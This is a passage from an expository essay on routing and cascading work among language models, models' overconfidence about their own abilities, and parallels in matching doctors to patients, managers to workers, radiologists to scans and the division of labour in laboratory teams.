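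Other confidence scores carry almost no information about whether an answer is right. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) tested entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words and should be higher when the model is less certain. The small models in the study had nearly zero entropy whether their answers were right or wrong, so no threshold could separate the two.

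A cascade can instead ask several small models and pass the question to a larger one when their answers differ in meaning, as *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) proposes. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and the errors of Kohli's nine judges were substantially correlated. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) notes that the larger model can also check the smaller model's answer, because verifying an answer usually costs much less than writing a new one. Its cascade then applies a second threshold and declines to answer if it is still too uncertain.

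### Judging one's own chances

An agent that could predict its own failures would avoid wasted first attempts. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could do from those they couldn't, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Claude models.

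In a second experiment, each model received nine job offers in turn. A successful job earned $1 and a failed one lost $1, and the researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them. A model that accepted every offer would break even on average, while one that accepted only the jobs it could do would average 50 cents an offer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the offers, and its profits rose, mostly because it became more cautious. It got no better at telling which jobs it could do. GPT-4.1 went on accepting too many and roughly broke even. The models chose sensibly given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high.

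An agent doesn't necessarily get better at estimating its chance of success once it has started a task. When Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to update their estimates during longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at judging their success at the end than at the beginning. An agent that decides when to call for help may therefore call too late.

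These models date from 2025 or earlier, but overconfidence also appears in later work. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to choose between solving a question and delegating it. Every model chose to solve more often than it succeeded, and some chose to solve almost everything. The paper adds that a model could delegate the right number of questions but still choose the wrong ones.

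A record of past results may be more useful than an agent's opinion of itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in particular ways. The correlation between their predictions and their actual behaviour was 0.04 when they were given only a description of the test, and 0.19 when they were given their own past results. A different model given the same results reached 0.28. This suggests that someone other than the solver should make the prediction, although the study was about behaviour in general and its figures may not carry over to success at solving problems.

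An agent's record has to be specific to the task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill were a fairly unreliable guide to their success. It also found that a model's performance varied widely between prediction tasks on the same dataset, so a good record in a subject does not guarantee success on another task in that subject.

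### Training a router

A router learns from a table showing which models answered which questions correctly. It turns each new question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then uses the table to estimate each model's chance of success. The simplest method finds the most similar questions in the table and checks which models got them right. RouteLLM (2024), an early router, learned from people's preferences between answers to choose between a stronger and a weaker model.

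To take cost into account, many routers choose the model with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × chance of success − λ × cost,

where λ is the weight on saving money. Suppose the strong model has a 90% chance and a cost of 1, and the weak one has a 70% chance and a cost of 0.1. At λ = 0.1 the scores are 0.71 and 0.62, so the router picks the strong model. At λ = 0.3 they are 0.33 and 0.46, and it picks the weak one. As in the workshop, the choice depends on the strong solver's lead, with the extra cost now weighed against it.

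In the 100-problem example, a perfect router would send the strong solver only the 20 problems that it alone can solve. This would solve 90 problems at a cost of 280, compared with 400 for the perfect cascade. The router avoids the first attempts on those 20 problems and the strong solver's attempts on the 10 that nobody can solve.

Prediction errors soon remove this advantage. Sending an easy problem to the strong solver wastes 9 units of cost, while sending a hard one to the weak solver may leave it unsolved. Suppose the router sends the weak solver a fifth of the problems it can't solve, and sends the strong solver a tenth of those the weak one could have solved. It then solves 86 problems at a cost of 379, slightly below the cascade's cost with the same error rates. But the router has to judge without seeing an answer. If its error rates rise to 40% and 30%, it solves 82 problems at a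 cost of 451, which is worse than the cascade on both counts.

Real routers make many such errors. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. On average the best five were within 0.22 percentage points of each other, and looking up similar questions did about as well as more elaborate methods. Even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points less accurate than an oracle, an imaginary router that always picks a model that answers correctly, if there is one.

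Most of the gap came from hard questions, which only a few models answered correctly. In the team's own benchmark of nine models, these made up 14% of the questions but 65% of the gap. The routers had mainly learned which models were good overall, so they made much the same choices on hard questions as on easy ones. Lu and colleagues then gave eight routers more than ten times as much training data, larger encoders to represent the questions, and more thorough training, but accuracy rose by only 1.24 points on average. They suggest that a router may need to see part of a model's attempt, which would make routing more like escalation.

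No real router can match the oracle, which chooses once the results are known and so benefits from lucky answers. But luck seems to explain little of the gap. When Lu and colleagues drew ten answers from each model and used the majority result, about 93% of the gap remained.

A router can also score well without matching models to problems. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes routers that made the right choice on 79% of a set of general instructions because the smallest model was the right choice for 79% of them and the routers almost never picked a larger one. On medical exam questions, such a router got 39% right, although at least one of the available models could answer about 83% of them. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) examines routers with the opposite problem, which use the strongest model too often.

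### Comparison with the best single model

If a group already has a good solver, a router is useful only if it beats using that solver for everything. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, tested routers on 13 leading models, of which GPT-5 was the most accurate. At best, routing was 4% more accurate than GPT-5 in relative terms, or 31.7% cheaper at the same accuracy. Several methods did worse than GPT-5, and FrugalGPT was among those that struggled to save money without losing accuracy. The commercial router OpenRouter, which used its own set of models, was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5.

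In *RouterArena*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 routers on 8,400 questions. Two cost about 35% less than their own best model while losing under 2% in accuracy. Another matched its best model's accuracy but cost almost four times as much. Most routers got at least 89% of easy questions right but often fewer than 10% of hard ones. Rewording a question or adding typing errors often changed which model several of the routers chose, even though the question was no harder.

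Older results can be more favourable. *LLMRank* (2025) reports a router that beat the best single model in its pool, but that model was a version of GPT-4 from 2023. Studies are also hard to compare. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, notes that every method in its tables beats at least one rival under that method's own test procedure, but the studies use different measures, sets of models and ways of counting cost.

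Wang, White and colleagues (2026) made the toughest comparison in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*. They tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions, and compared each with a random choice between two good models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, at the same overall cost as the router. The last row of the 100-problem table uses the same kind of baseline. No router beat the random choice. The routers fell short by 1.0 to 10.5 points, and the difference was statistically significant in every setting except one, which used a router that Wang and colleagues had fitted to their own training questions. The result was the same when the random choice was restricted to models that each router could use.

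The routers' choices had little to do with difficulty. On a scale from −1 to 1, the association between a question's difficulty and the chosen model's ability never exceeded 0.20. Wang and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring routers encourages this. Under the Rasch model, a stronger model's lead over a weaker one is largest on problems whose difficulty is halfway between their abilities, as it was for Ana and Carla. In a test that sent a fifth of the questions from a weak model to a strong one, sending the second-hardest fifth gave accuracy 6.3 points higher than sending the hardest fifth.

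Scoring by cost also favours questions with short answers, which are cheap to escalate. Escalating the fifth of questions with the shortest answers gave accuracy only 1.6 points lower than escalating the hardest fifth, at 1.5% of the price. A router with a fixed budget can therefore score well by using its strong model on short-answer questions, which tend to be easier.

Wang and colleagues think that routers should send the hardest questions to the strongest model even when no model can answer them. Attempts at such questions earn no credit under the usual scoring, but a user might still prefer the stronger model's attempt because it could be partly right. They present this as a judgement about what users want. If partial answers have value, the strong model's lead on very hard questions may be larger than a count of right answers shows. Otherwise, the money would be better spent on moderately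 hard questions.

Their own router did respond to difficulty, but it was no more accurate than the random choice. There was little to gain, because Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less. Even with perfect knowledge of difficulty, routing among more than two models added at most one point.

This seems to conflict with the gains that Li and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models and baselines. Li and colleagues compared routers with GPT-5 alone, in a pool where cheaper models matched the expensive ones on some mathematics and general questions. A router can exploit this by matching models to subjects, without judging difficulty. In the newer set of 26 models, a single ability score described nearly all the differences between models, and allowing for specialisms barely improved predictions. Choosing a good pair of models mattered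 more there than deciding which of the two should answer each question.

### Routers in use

The most widely used router was probably the one OpenAI launched with GPT-5 in August 2025. *Introducing GPT-5* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them in real time. In the *RouterArena* tests, GPT-5 was the most accurate system at every level of difficulty, but cost much more than most others.

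Within days, users complained about worse performance and the loss of favourite models, and many blamed the router (Fortune, 2025). Even so, the router increased the use of the stronger model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users who used reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

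In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on its cheapest plan, and gave them the fast model by default. It kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers. The Decoder reports that, according to OpenAI, the users who lost the router preferred the standard chat experience. Accuracy per dollar doesn't account for waiting time, which may matter more to people with simple questions. The router had also sent messages showing signs of psychological distress to models better suited to handle them, so it had been sorting by stakes as well as by difficulty.

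Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, released a router in 2026 that does this openly. It scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that, on Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how a single mid-priced model would score for the same money. InfoQ adds that practitioners have questioned how the router keeps track of stakes over a long session, since a request such as "yes, go ahead" looks trivial alone but can approve the deletion of a database.

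## Matching people to cases in medicine and manufacturing

A clinic that assigns patients to doctors is also routing, but to people instead of language models. Good doctors are scarce and slow to train, so a clinic may do better to keep its staff and change which patients each doctor sees. To calculate the gain, a researcher needs to know how each doctor would have done with other doctors' patients.

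Ordinary records rarely show how skilled a doctor is, because a doctor whose patients stay out of hospital may just work in a suburb where most people are healthy. Some of the best evidence comes from a Swedish video service that gave patients the first available doctor, which made the assignment close to random.

### Video doctors in Sweden

In the newest version of a study of this service, Dahlstrand estimates that emergency room visits would fall by 4.4% if high-risk patients saw the doctors who are best at preventing such visits. The standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a fall of about 2% to 7%. Reassignment could also lead to 3.1% fewer antibiotic prescriptions that break official guidelines, with the same standard error. Both figures come from simulations using data on patients who saw whichever doctor was free.

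An earlier draft, Dahlstrand's *Defying Distance?* (2023), explains the method in detail. The data cover about 200,000 patients and 150 doctors between 2016 and 2018. About 82% of patients had asked for the first available doctor, who could be anywhere in the country. Dahlstrand used only these patients' first visits. She left out child medicine specialists because the service tended to send children to them. Among the remaining doctors working in the same three-hour shift, neither doctors nor patients could choose whom they met, and the doctors' characteristics were unrelated to those of their patients.

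Dahlstrand then used three separate sets of data. Dahlstrand predicted each patient's risk from health records that predated the video service, and estimated each doctor's skill from the doctor's first 600 random visits, about three months' work. The later visits, with different patients, showed what happened when doctors of a given skill met patients of a given risk. If the same visits had been used for both of the last two steps, a doctor who had merely been lucky would have looked skilled, and the same lucky results would have seemed to confirm that skill.

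The main outcome in this draft was avoidable hospitalisation, a hospital stay that adequate primary care could have prevented. Dahlstrand predicted it using a simple formula with six variables, including age, chronic diseases and earlier hospital stays. A more complex machine-learning method predicted little better. About 6% of patients with the highest 1% of scores had an avoidable hospitalisation within three months of the video visit, compared with about 0.2% of all patients.

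Dahlstrand measured each doctor's skill as the average result across that doctor's patients, adjusted for the patients' characteristics and the time of the visit. Because these averages are noisy, she shrank each one towards the overall average, more strongly where the estimate was less reliable. She then compared the top 10% of doctors with the rest.

For the riskiest 1% of patients, seeing a top doctor reduced avoidable hospitalisations by about 90%. For everyone else it made no detectable difference. This is a strong case of complementarity, and it means that a clinic can move its top doctors to high-risk patients at little cost to the patients they leave. The regression results give roughly these figures for every 10,000 patients:

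| | Random assignment | After reassignment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients who see a top doctor | 10 | 100 |
| High-risk patients who see another doctor | 90 | 0 |
| Avoidable hospitalisations, high-risk patients | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Avoidable hospitalisations, other patients | 24 | 24 |

The total falls by 18%, from about 30 to 25, close to the 20% Dahlstrand obtained from the full simulation. Only the high-risk patients and those they swap with change doctors, and together they make up 2% of patients. More than half of these swaps could happen within the same shift, so few patients would have to wait longer.

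### Why the estimate shrank

The table also shows that high-risk patients account for only about a fifth of all avoidable hospitalisations. To reach the 20% figure, the top doctors would have to prevent nearly all the avoidable hospitalisations in this group.

The evidence that they could do so rests on very few events. Of the 95,816 later visits, about 960 would have been with high-risk patients, and only about 100 of those patients would have seen a top doctor. The estimates imply that this group had about one avoidable hospitalisation, whereas it would have had six or seven with ordinary doctors.

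Luck also affects who counts as a top doctor. At a rate of 0.2%, a doctor's first 600 patients have 1.2 avoidable hospitalisations on average, and a doctor of exactly average skill would have none about 30% of the time. Pulling the estimates towards the average makes them less extreme, but it can't separate the lucky doctors from the good ones. Testing the ranking on new patients helps guard against mistaking luck for skill, because luck doesn't carry over, but it can't make up for having so few hospitalisations to count.

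Later versions report smaller gains. Dahlstrand (2024), in *Matchning mellan läkare och patienter*, a Swedish report for policymakers, used data on 354 doctors and 215,739 patients and estimated an 8% fall in avoidable hospitalisations. The estimated fall in guideline-breaking antibiotic prescriptions went from 10% in the 2023 draft to 3% in the 2024 report, and has stayed at 3% since. The 4.4% in the newest version refers to emergency room visits, so it is not a further revision of the 20%. Emergency room visits are much more common than avoidable hospitalisations, so the estimate depends less on a few patients.

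Even the smaller gains might not apply to primary care in general. The average patient in the 2024 report was 30 years old, compared with 41 in the Swedish population, and 56% lived in big-city municipalities, compared with 32% nationally. An older group would contain more high-risk patients, who would need more of the top doctors' time.

### Different kinds of skill

The study found no doctors who were best overall, so these results do not support simply sending the sickest patients to the best doctors. In the 2023 draft, Dahlstrand measured three skills: preventing avoidable hospitalisations, following antibiotic guidelines, and informing patients well enough that they did not contact another clinic within a week. Doctors who were good at one were not generally good at the others. Those who followed the antibiotic guidelines more closely were slightly worse at preventing repeat contacts,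 perhaps because patients refused antibiotics sought them elsewhere.

Patients also differed in which skills they needed from a doctor. A frail patient with several chronic diseases should see a doctor who is good at spotting serious illness. A healthy patient who has often taken antibiotics should see one who is good at refusing to prescribe them. When Dahlstrand simulated reassigning patients to prevent hospitalisations, the other two outcomes did not get worse. If the same doctors had been best at everything, the two groups of patients would have competed for them. The gain therefore comes largely from comparative advantage.

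Measurement error could exaggerate the differences in kind, because it pulls the measured correlation between two related skills towards zero. This error is large for avoidable hospitalisations. But the newest version, which uses a more common outcome, again finds that doctors differ in kind and that reassignment can improve several outcomes at once.

In *Doing More with Less*, Currie and Zhang (2022) studied clinics for US military veterans, some of which also assign patients on a first-come, first-served basis. According to Dahlstrand's summary, doctors who were good at preventing avoidable hospitalisations also did well on closely related outcomes, such as deaths and hospital stays for circulatory disease. But doctors who complied better with guidelines on mental health screening were slightly worse at preventing hospitalisations. A single scale of ability may therefore work for a narrow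 set of related outcomes but not for a doctor's whole job.

The top Swedish doctors differed from their colleagues mainly in recognising the few cases that a video call could not settle and sending those patients on. They were 11 percentage points more likely than other doctors to tell a high-risk patient to seek in-person care, though this estimate is uncertain (standard error 6 points), and 9 points less likely to give such a patient only advice. They treated other patients much as their colleagues did, and their consultations with high-risk patients were no longer than those of other doctors.

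Patients could not have found these doctors on their own. They were generally more satisfied with the top doctors, but high-risk patients, who had the most to gain, were no more satisfied with them than other patients were. A system that let patients choose doctors by satisfaction ratings would therefore miss most of the benefit.

Dahlstrand also compared reassignment with better hiring, which was simulated by having doctors above the median in all three skills work 70% more hours and the others work less. Avoidable hospitalisations did not fall significantly, and guideline-breaking prescriptions fell by 4%, less than half the reduction from matching in the same draft. In the 2024 report, matching still reduced hospitalisations more than hiring did. For antibiotics, a large enough rise in general competence could have a similar effect to matching, but might be difficult or expensive to achieve.

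### Fairness and minimum standards

Assignments that improve the overall result can leave some people worse off. In the Swedish simulations, improving the overall result mostly helped the poorest patients too, because they had the highest risk of an avoidable hospitalisation. Reassigning doctors by risk moved the top doctors towards those patients, although the formula did not include income. When Dahlstrand instead gave the doctors who were best at preventing hospitalisations to the richest patients, avoidable hospitalisations rose by about 5% compared with random assignment.

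The municipalities with the largest shares of high-risk patients were all outside the cities, and in some of them the share was 20 times the national average. Of the doctors whose region was known, about half lived in the Stockholm region, which has less than a quarter of Sweden's population. Video calls can connect patients with doctors who live far away. For in-person visits, the 2024 report suggests that a big-city region could probably achieve about the same gains with only its own doctors, though not all of these estimates were statistically significant. The data were too limited to judge rural regions.

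A manufacturing firm may have good reason to reject the assignment with the highest total output. In *No Line Left Behind*, Adhvaryu, Bassi and colleagues (2020) studied six garment factories in India, where managers run lines of sewing workers. The better managers tended to have the weaker workers, even though good managers added more to output when their workers were good too. Adhvaryu and colleagues estimated that pairing the best managers with the best workers would raise productivity by 1% to 4%.

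The firm gave up this gain because its buyers required a minimum from every line. Suppose that a line's hourly output is 100 garments multiplied by the manager's skill and the workers' skill, and that each skill is either 1.1 or 0.9:

| | First line | Second line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good manager with good workers, weak with weak | 121 | 81 | 202 |
| Good manager with weak workers, weak with good | 99 | 99 | 198 |

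These numbers are invented, but the 2% difference in total output is within the range that Adhvaryu and colleagues found. If a buyer needs at least 90 garments an hour from each line, only the mixed pairing meets that requirement, so the firm gives up four garments an hour to keep the customer.

This is matching people to people, and a team of weak workers is not a problem that a manager either solves or fails to solve. But such a team is probably harder to run. If so, the firm was giving its strongest managers the hardest lines, as the common answer recommends, even though this lowered total output.

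The repair workshop can face the same choice. With machines of difficulty 4 and 2 in the Rasch model, reversed assignment produces more repairs on average than sorted assignment. But reversing gives the owner of the harder machine a 2% chance of a repair and the other owner 50%, while sorting gives both 12%. With two agents and two problems in this model, sorting always gives the owner with the lower chance better odds than reversing would, because it makes the gaps between ability and difficulty more even. A workshop that had promised every customer a fair attempt could therefore choose sorted assignment and accept fewer repairs.

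A minimum standard doesn't always support that choice. If the workshop promises each customer a 40% chance of a successful repair, it can't keep that promise for these two machines with either assignment, and spreading the effort evenly only makes both repairs unlikely. The workshop would do better to send one machine elsewhere and give the other to Ana.

### Reassignments that people carried out

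The gains in the Swedish and Indian studies are predictions. A simulation can show how a doctor's results vary between past patients, but its predictions depend on the doctor working just as well with a different mix. A doctor who sees one high-risk patient a week may pay that patient special attention, while one who sees ten a day may tire, or may learn to recognise such patients faster.

An experiment at the United States Air Force Academy shows how badly such a prediction can fail. Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013), in *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?*, first studied data from years when the academy had placed new students in groups at random. The data suggested that the weakest students did better in groups with many strong ones. The economists designed groups to exploit this, and the academy placed half of the new students in them. The weakest students in the designed groups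 did worse than those in the ordinary groups. They appear to have avoided the strong students and kept to others like themselves.

This experiment also matched people to people, and it failed because students chose their own friends. A patient on a video call has less freedom to undo an assignment, so the Swedish predictions may be more reliable. The video service began experimenting with matching after the period Dahlstrand studied. A randomised comparison of matched and unmatched patients would test the predictions much better than any further simulation.

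A large trial of this kind in Swedish breast screening varied how many radiologists read a scan, but not which ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026, *The Lancet*) reports results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI program gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

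| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI procedure found more cancers with no more false alarms, and earlier results from the trial showed it needed 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are an important check because they include cancers the radiologists missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of almost a fifth.

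The procedure found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Finding a cancer early can still be valuable, but the higher share found at screening doesn't mean that the standard procedure missed 76 cancers that would soon have become apparent.

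The trial also can't show how much of the improvement came from how radiologists were allocated, because the program also marked suspicious areas on the scans. The saving in work clearly came from the allocation, since most scans had one reader instead of two. The detection of extra cancers probably came from the marks and the scores, because removing a second reader is unlikely to reveal more cancers by itself. To separate the two effects, a trial would need another group in which the risk score decided the number of readers but the radiologists saw neither the score nor the marks.

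A high score means that cancer is likely, but the scan may still be easy to read because some cancers are obvious. The second radiologist therefore reads the scans where a mistake is most likely to matter, which may not be the ones a single radiologist is most likely to misread. The rule also doesn't consider which radiologists are better at reading scans. To learn whether the best radiologists should read the riskiest scans, a screening programme would have to measure how much their advantage over their colleagues changes with the score.

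## Division of labour in laboratory teams

In most laboratory experiments on teams, a few strangers receive a problem and divide the work however they like, whereas in the clinics and factories described above somebody assigned it. These experiments can show whether people find a good division of labour on their own, and whether dividing the work that way makes them more accurate.

### What to compare a team with

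Three people will usually outperform one, if only because there are more of them. Psychologists therefore compare a team with a *nominal group*, which is the same number of people working alone on the same problem. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each have an independent 50% chance of diagnosing a fault. If they work alone, at least one of them will get it right 87.5% of the time. If they work together and succeed 80% of the time, the team does better than any of its members but worse than the nominal group.

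That calculation assumes that the workshop can recognise the right diagnosis. If it can't, it has to pick one person's answer, so researchers often compare a team with a single member of the nominal group, either one chosen at random or, as a harder test, the best one.

"Best" can mean the person with the best past results, whom a manager could have picked beforehand, or the person who did best on the problem itself. Someone can be best in the second sense through luck alone. If people are equally able and their scores follow a bell curve, the highest of three scores averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of six averages 1.27.

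### Simple and complex tasks

Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, varied the complexity of one kind of task. Participants assigned students to rooms. Each student valued the rooms differently, and participants tried to maximise the total value while obeying rules such as "C and F can't live in the same room". A simple version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a complex one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The team ranked the versions by how long a computer program needed to find the best solution, so the ranking didn't depend on who attempted them.

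In the first phase, 1,200 people did the task alone, which measured each person's skill. In the second, 196 teams of three and 234 individuals completed five versions of the task, with up to ten minutes for each. Team members could send text messages and move different students at the same time. The best member of a nominal group was the one with the best results in the first phase.

The average score fell from about 95% of the maximum on the simplest version to about 85% on the most complex, and the average time rose from two minutes to six. Overall, teams scored about 0.13 standard deviations higher than a random individual and about 0.08 lower than the highest-scoring one. Teams had no speed advantage on the simplest version, but they were as fast as the fastest individual on the most complex. Their score per minute was lower than that of the selected individuals on simple versions and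 higher on the most complex.

The timing of each move, recorded by the software, helps to explain the pattern. On the most complex version, teams reached their best solution sooner than the fastest individuals did. But at every level of complexity, they spent longer trying alternatives after finding their best solution, and longer deciding to submit. The time lost to coordination was therefore roughly fixed, while the benefit grew with complexity. The benefit may have come from dividing the work, but Almaatouq and colleagues couldn't rule out other explanations, such as teams settling more readily for a good enough answer.

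Teams also tried more solutions than individuals, and more varied ones, but the best solution they found was no better than the highest-scoring individual's. They failed to submit their best solution 14% of the time, compared with 6% for that individual. Saving the best solution so far would easily fix this. A leader with the power to end the discussion might shorten the delay.

Score per minute here is based on elapsed time, regardless of how many people are working. A group with several problems to solve could give each person a different one instead of working as a team. Three people who each take six minutes solve three problems in six minutes. A team of three would have to solve each problem in two minutes to keep up, but the teams in the experiment only matched the fastest individual. Unless that individual was about three times as fast as the average one, separate work would have produced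 more. Teamwork makes more sense when one answer is urgent and the other problems can wait.

The companion paper, *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2023), reports that teams that exchanged more messages took longer and scored no higher. Teams whose members alternated moves were faster than teams whose members each made long runs of moves. The researchers did not control how much teams talked or took turns, so a team may have talked more because it was already struggling.

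A smaller study, *Better together?* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite effect of complexity. Its 85 participants did the room task alone or in online teams of three that could see and talk to each other. Teams did better than individuals on simple versions and worse on complex ones. But the researchers had calculated that they needed 151 participants, and they had only seven teams at each level of complexity. Their complex version had eight students and six rooms, which allows about 1.7 million arrangements before the rules are applied, compared with about 18 million billion for the version with 18 students and eight rooms. Their "complex" task may have been too small for the benefits of teamwork to outweigh the drawbacks of having to talk.

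### Other kinds of task

*The Task Space* (Hu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 tasks at three levels of complexity, with 1,231 participants working alone, in threes or in sixes. For the room task, the advantage of small teams over a random individual again grew with complexity. In Whac-a-Mole, a game of hitting targets as they pop up, the advantage of teams shrank with complexity. These differing results make it unsafe to conclude that hard problems in general suit teams.

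Teams beat a random individual in 93% of the 120 combinations of task, complexity and team size, and beat the best individual in 26%. Their performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60% better, depending on the conditions. The comparison with the best individual is especially demanding because that person was whoever scored highest on the task itself.

Hu and colleagues used ratings of each task on 24 features, and data from 15 of the tasks, to predict how well teams would do on the other five. The most useful feature was whether an answer could be shown to be correct. Teams did well at making words from a set of letters, where anyone can check a word and each member can look for different ones. They did much worse at writing advertisements, a similarly creative task, because they spent time debating which advertisement was appealing. Teams also tended to do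 better when a task had separate parts. These are correlations, because the experiment varied the tasks rather than the individual features.

*The more the merrier?* (Amir, Amir and colleagues, 2018) compared two classes of problems that were about equally hard to solve, but one had solutions that were easier to verify. Participants were significantly better at recognising both right and wrong solutions in that class. Two equally difficult problems can therefore differ in how much a team adds, since a member who finds the answer still has to convince the others.

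A team may not be justified even when it clearly outperforms the best individual. Teams asked to think of ways to group foods produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. But in earlier studies, the pooled ideas of people working alone outnumbered those of teams, even after duplicates were removed.

### How roles emerge

Teams could divide the room task in many ways, which makes their roles hard to study. *Self-organized division of cognitive labor* (Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone, 2021) used a simpler game. Two players look for a unicorn that is equally likely to be under one of 64 tiles or absent. They uncover tiles at the same time. Each player sees only what is under their own tiles, but a tile changes colour if both uncover it. Each guesses whether the unicorn is there and can see the other's guess. A correct guess earns 32 points and a wrong one loses 64. Players also lose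 points for tiles that they both uncovered.

A player who guesses without looking loses 16 points on average. A player who searches half the grid and finds nothing can be two-thirds sure that there is no unicorn, but guessing "absent" still earns zero points on average. If the partner searches the other half and guesses honestly, both players can be certain whether there is a unicorn, and each earns the full 32 points.

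Splitting the grid into left and right halves works as well as splitting it into top and bottom, and one player could even search everything while the other waits. The players can't choose between these divisions by calculating the expected score, and they can't discuss them. Even so, Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone found that most pairs ended up with an efficient division. In their computer model of the results, players are drawn to obvious patterns, such as one half of the grid, that resemble what they have just done. A player who happens to begin mostly on the left may then settle on the left half. In the reinforcement model of ants, small accidents similarly grow into lasting roles.

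*The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups* (Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues, 2024) reviews this game and two others. In one of them, Group Binary Search, players choose numbers that must add up to a hidden target, and learn only whether their total is too high or too low. If everybody reacts to the same message, the total overshoots, so it helps if some players adjust their numbers while others keep theirs the same. Goldstone and colleagues argue that roles form when people adjust their behaviour to complement what they expect others to do. *Doing Your Own Thing, Together* (Goldstone, 2025) adds that players coordinate well when each is consistent and differs from the rest.

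These games reward players for avoiding overlap, and it hardly matters who takes which role. But when abilities differ, dividing the work without overlap can be risky. *The importance of search strategy for finding targets in open terrain* considers police officers searching a field for evidence. If they divide the field, nobody checks the work of a poor searcher, who may look competent. In the study's experiments with hidden coins, the width of the strips people searched didn't predict their accuracy.

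Suppose one officer finds 80% of the objects in an area and the other finds 60%. If each searches half the area, they find 70% on average. If both search all of it independently, they find 92% but do twice the work. The second search is worthwhile if finding the extra 22% of the objects is worth more than what the officers could otherwise have done with the time.

### Knowing who knows what

A team that works together for longer can divide knowledge as well as tasks. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this *transactive memory*, a team's shared knowledge of who knows what. If everyone in a workshop knows that Ben understands bearings, the others can forget the details and ask him.

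In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance* (1995), Liang, Moreland and Argote taught students to assemble a radio, either alone or in the team of three they would later work in. When the teams assembled radios again, those that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes. In *Exploring the Performance Benefits of Group Training* (2000), Moreland and Myaskovsky tested whether this was simply because the teams had become used to working together. They trained some people alone and then gave them written information about their teammates' skills. These teams did about as well as teams that had trained together, which suggests that group training helped mainly because members learned one another's skills.

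Assigning work from outside can disrupt a division of labour that already works. In *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (1991), Wegner, Erber and Raymond asked dating couples and pairs of strangers to memorise facts on various topics. The couples remembered more than the strangers when left to themselves, but less when the experimenters told each partner which topics to remember. A manager who assigns work by test scores could similarly harm a team whose members already know who handles what.

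### Choosing the expert and choosing the problem

A team without a manager can give its hardest problem to its most able member only if its members can tell who that is. *Equality Bias Impairs Collective Decision-Making Across Cultures* (Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues, 2015) examined pairs who made visual judgements together in Denmark, Iran and China. The less accurate member gave too little weight to the partner's opinion, while the more accurate member gave too much. They did so even when they could see how accurate each had been and could earn money for being right. Weighting each person's opinion by the log-odds of that person being right would correct the error, but people apparently don't arrive at such weights by conversation.

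*When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* tested whether instructions improve team performance. In 79 teams of about four people, the average team scored almost ten points higher than its average member and almost exactly the same as its best one. Teams prompted to identify their best member scored 3 points above that member, and teams told to collaborate scored 1.4 above. Teams that chose their own method scored 1 to 2 points below. The four sets of instructions did not differ significantly overall (P = 0.08), so the pattern may be due to chance. A team could also match its best member's score without recognising who that member was, by combining several people's answers.

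Choosing a suitable problem may be easier, because people need to judge only which questions they can answer. In *Making a Wiser Crowd*, Bennett, Benjamin and colleagues (2018) let some participants choose which general-knowledge questions to answer and assigned questions to others. The combined answers of the participants who chose were more accurate.

A group can become more accurate when some of the members who don't know the answer abstain. Suppose nine people face a yes/no question, and on average three of them know the answer while the rest guess. Each is then right two thirds of the time, and a majority of nine such voters is right 85.5% of the time. If half of those who don't know abstain, six voters remain, each right 75% of the time. Their majority is right 89.6% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss.

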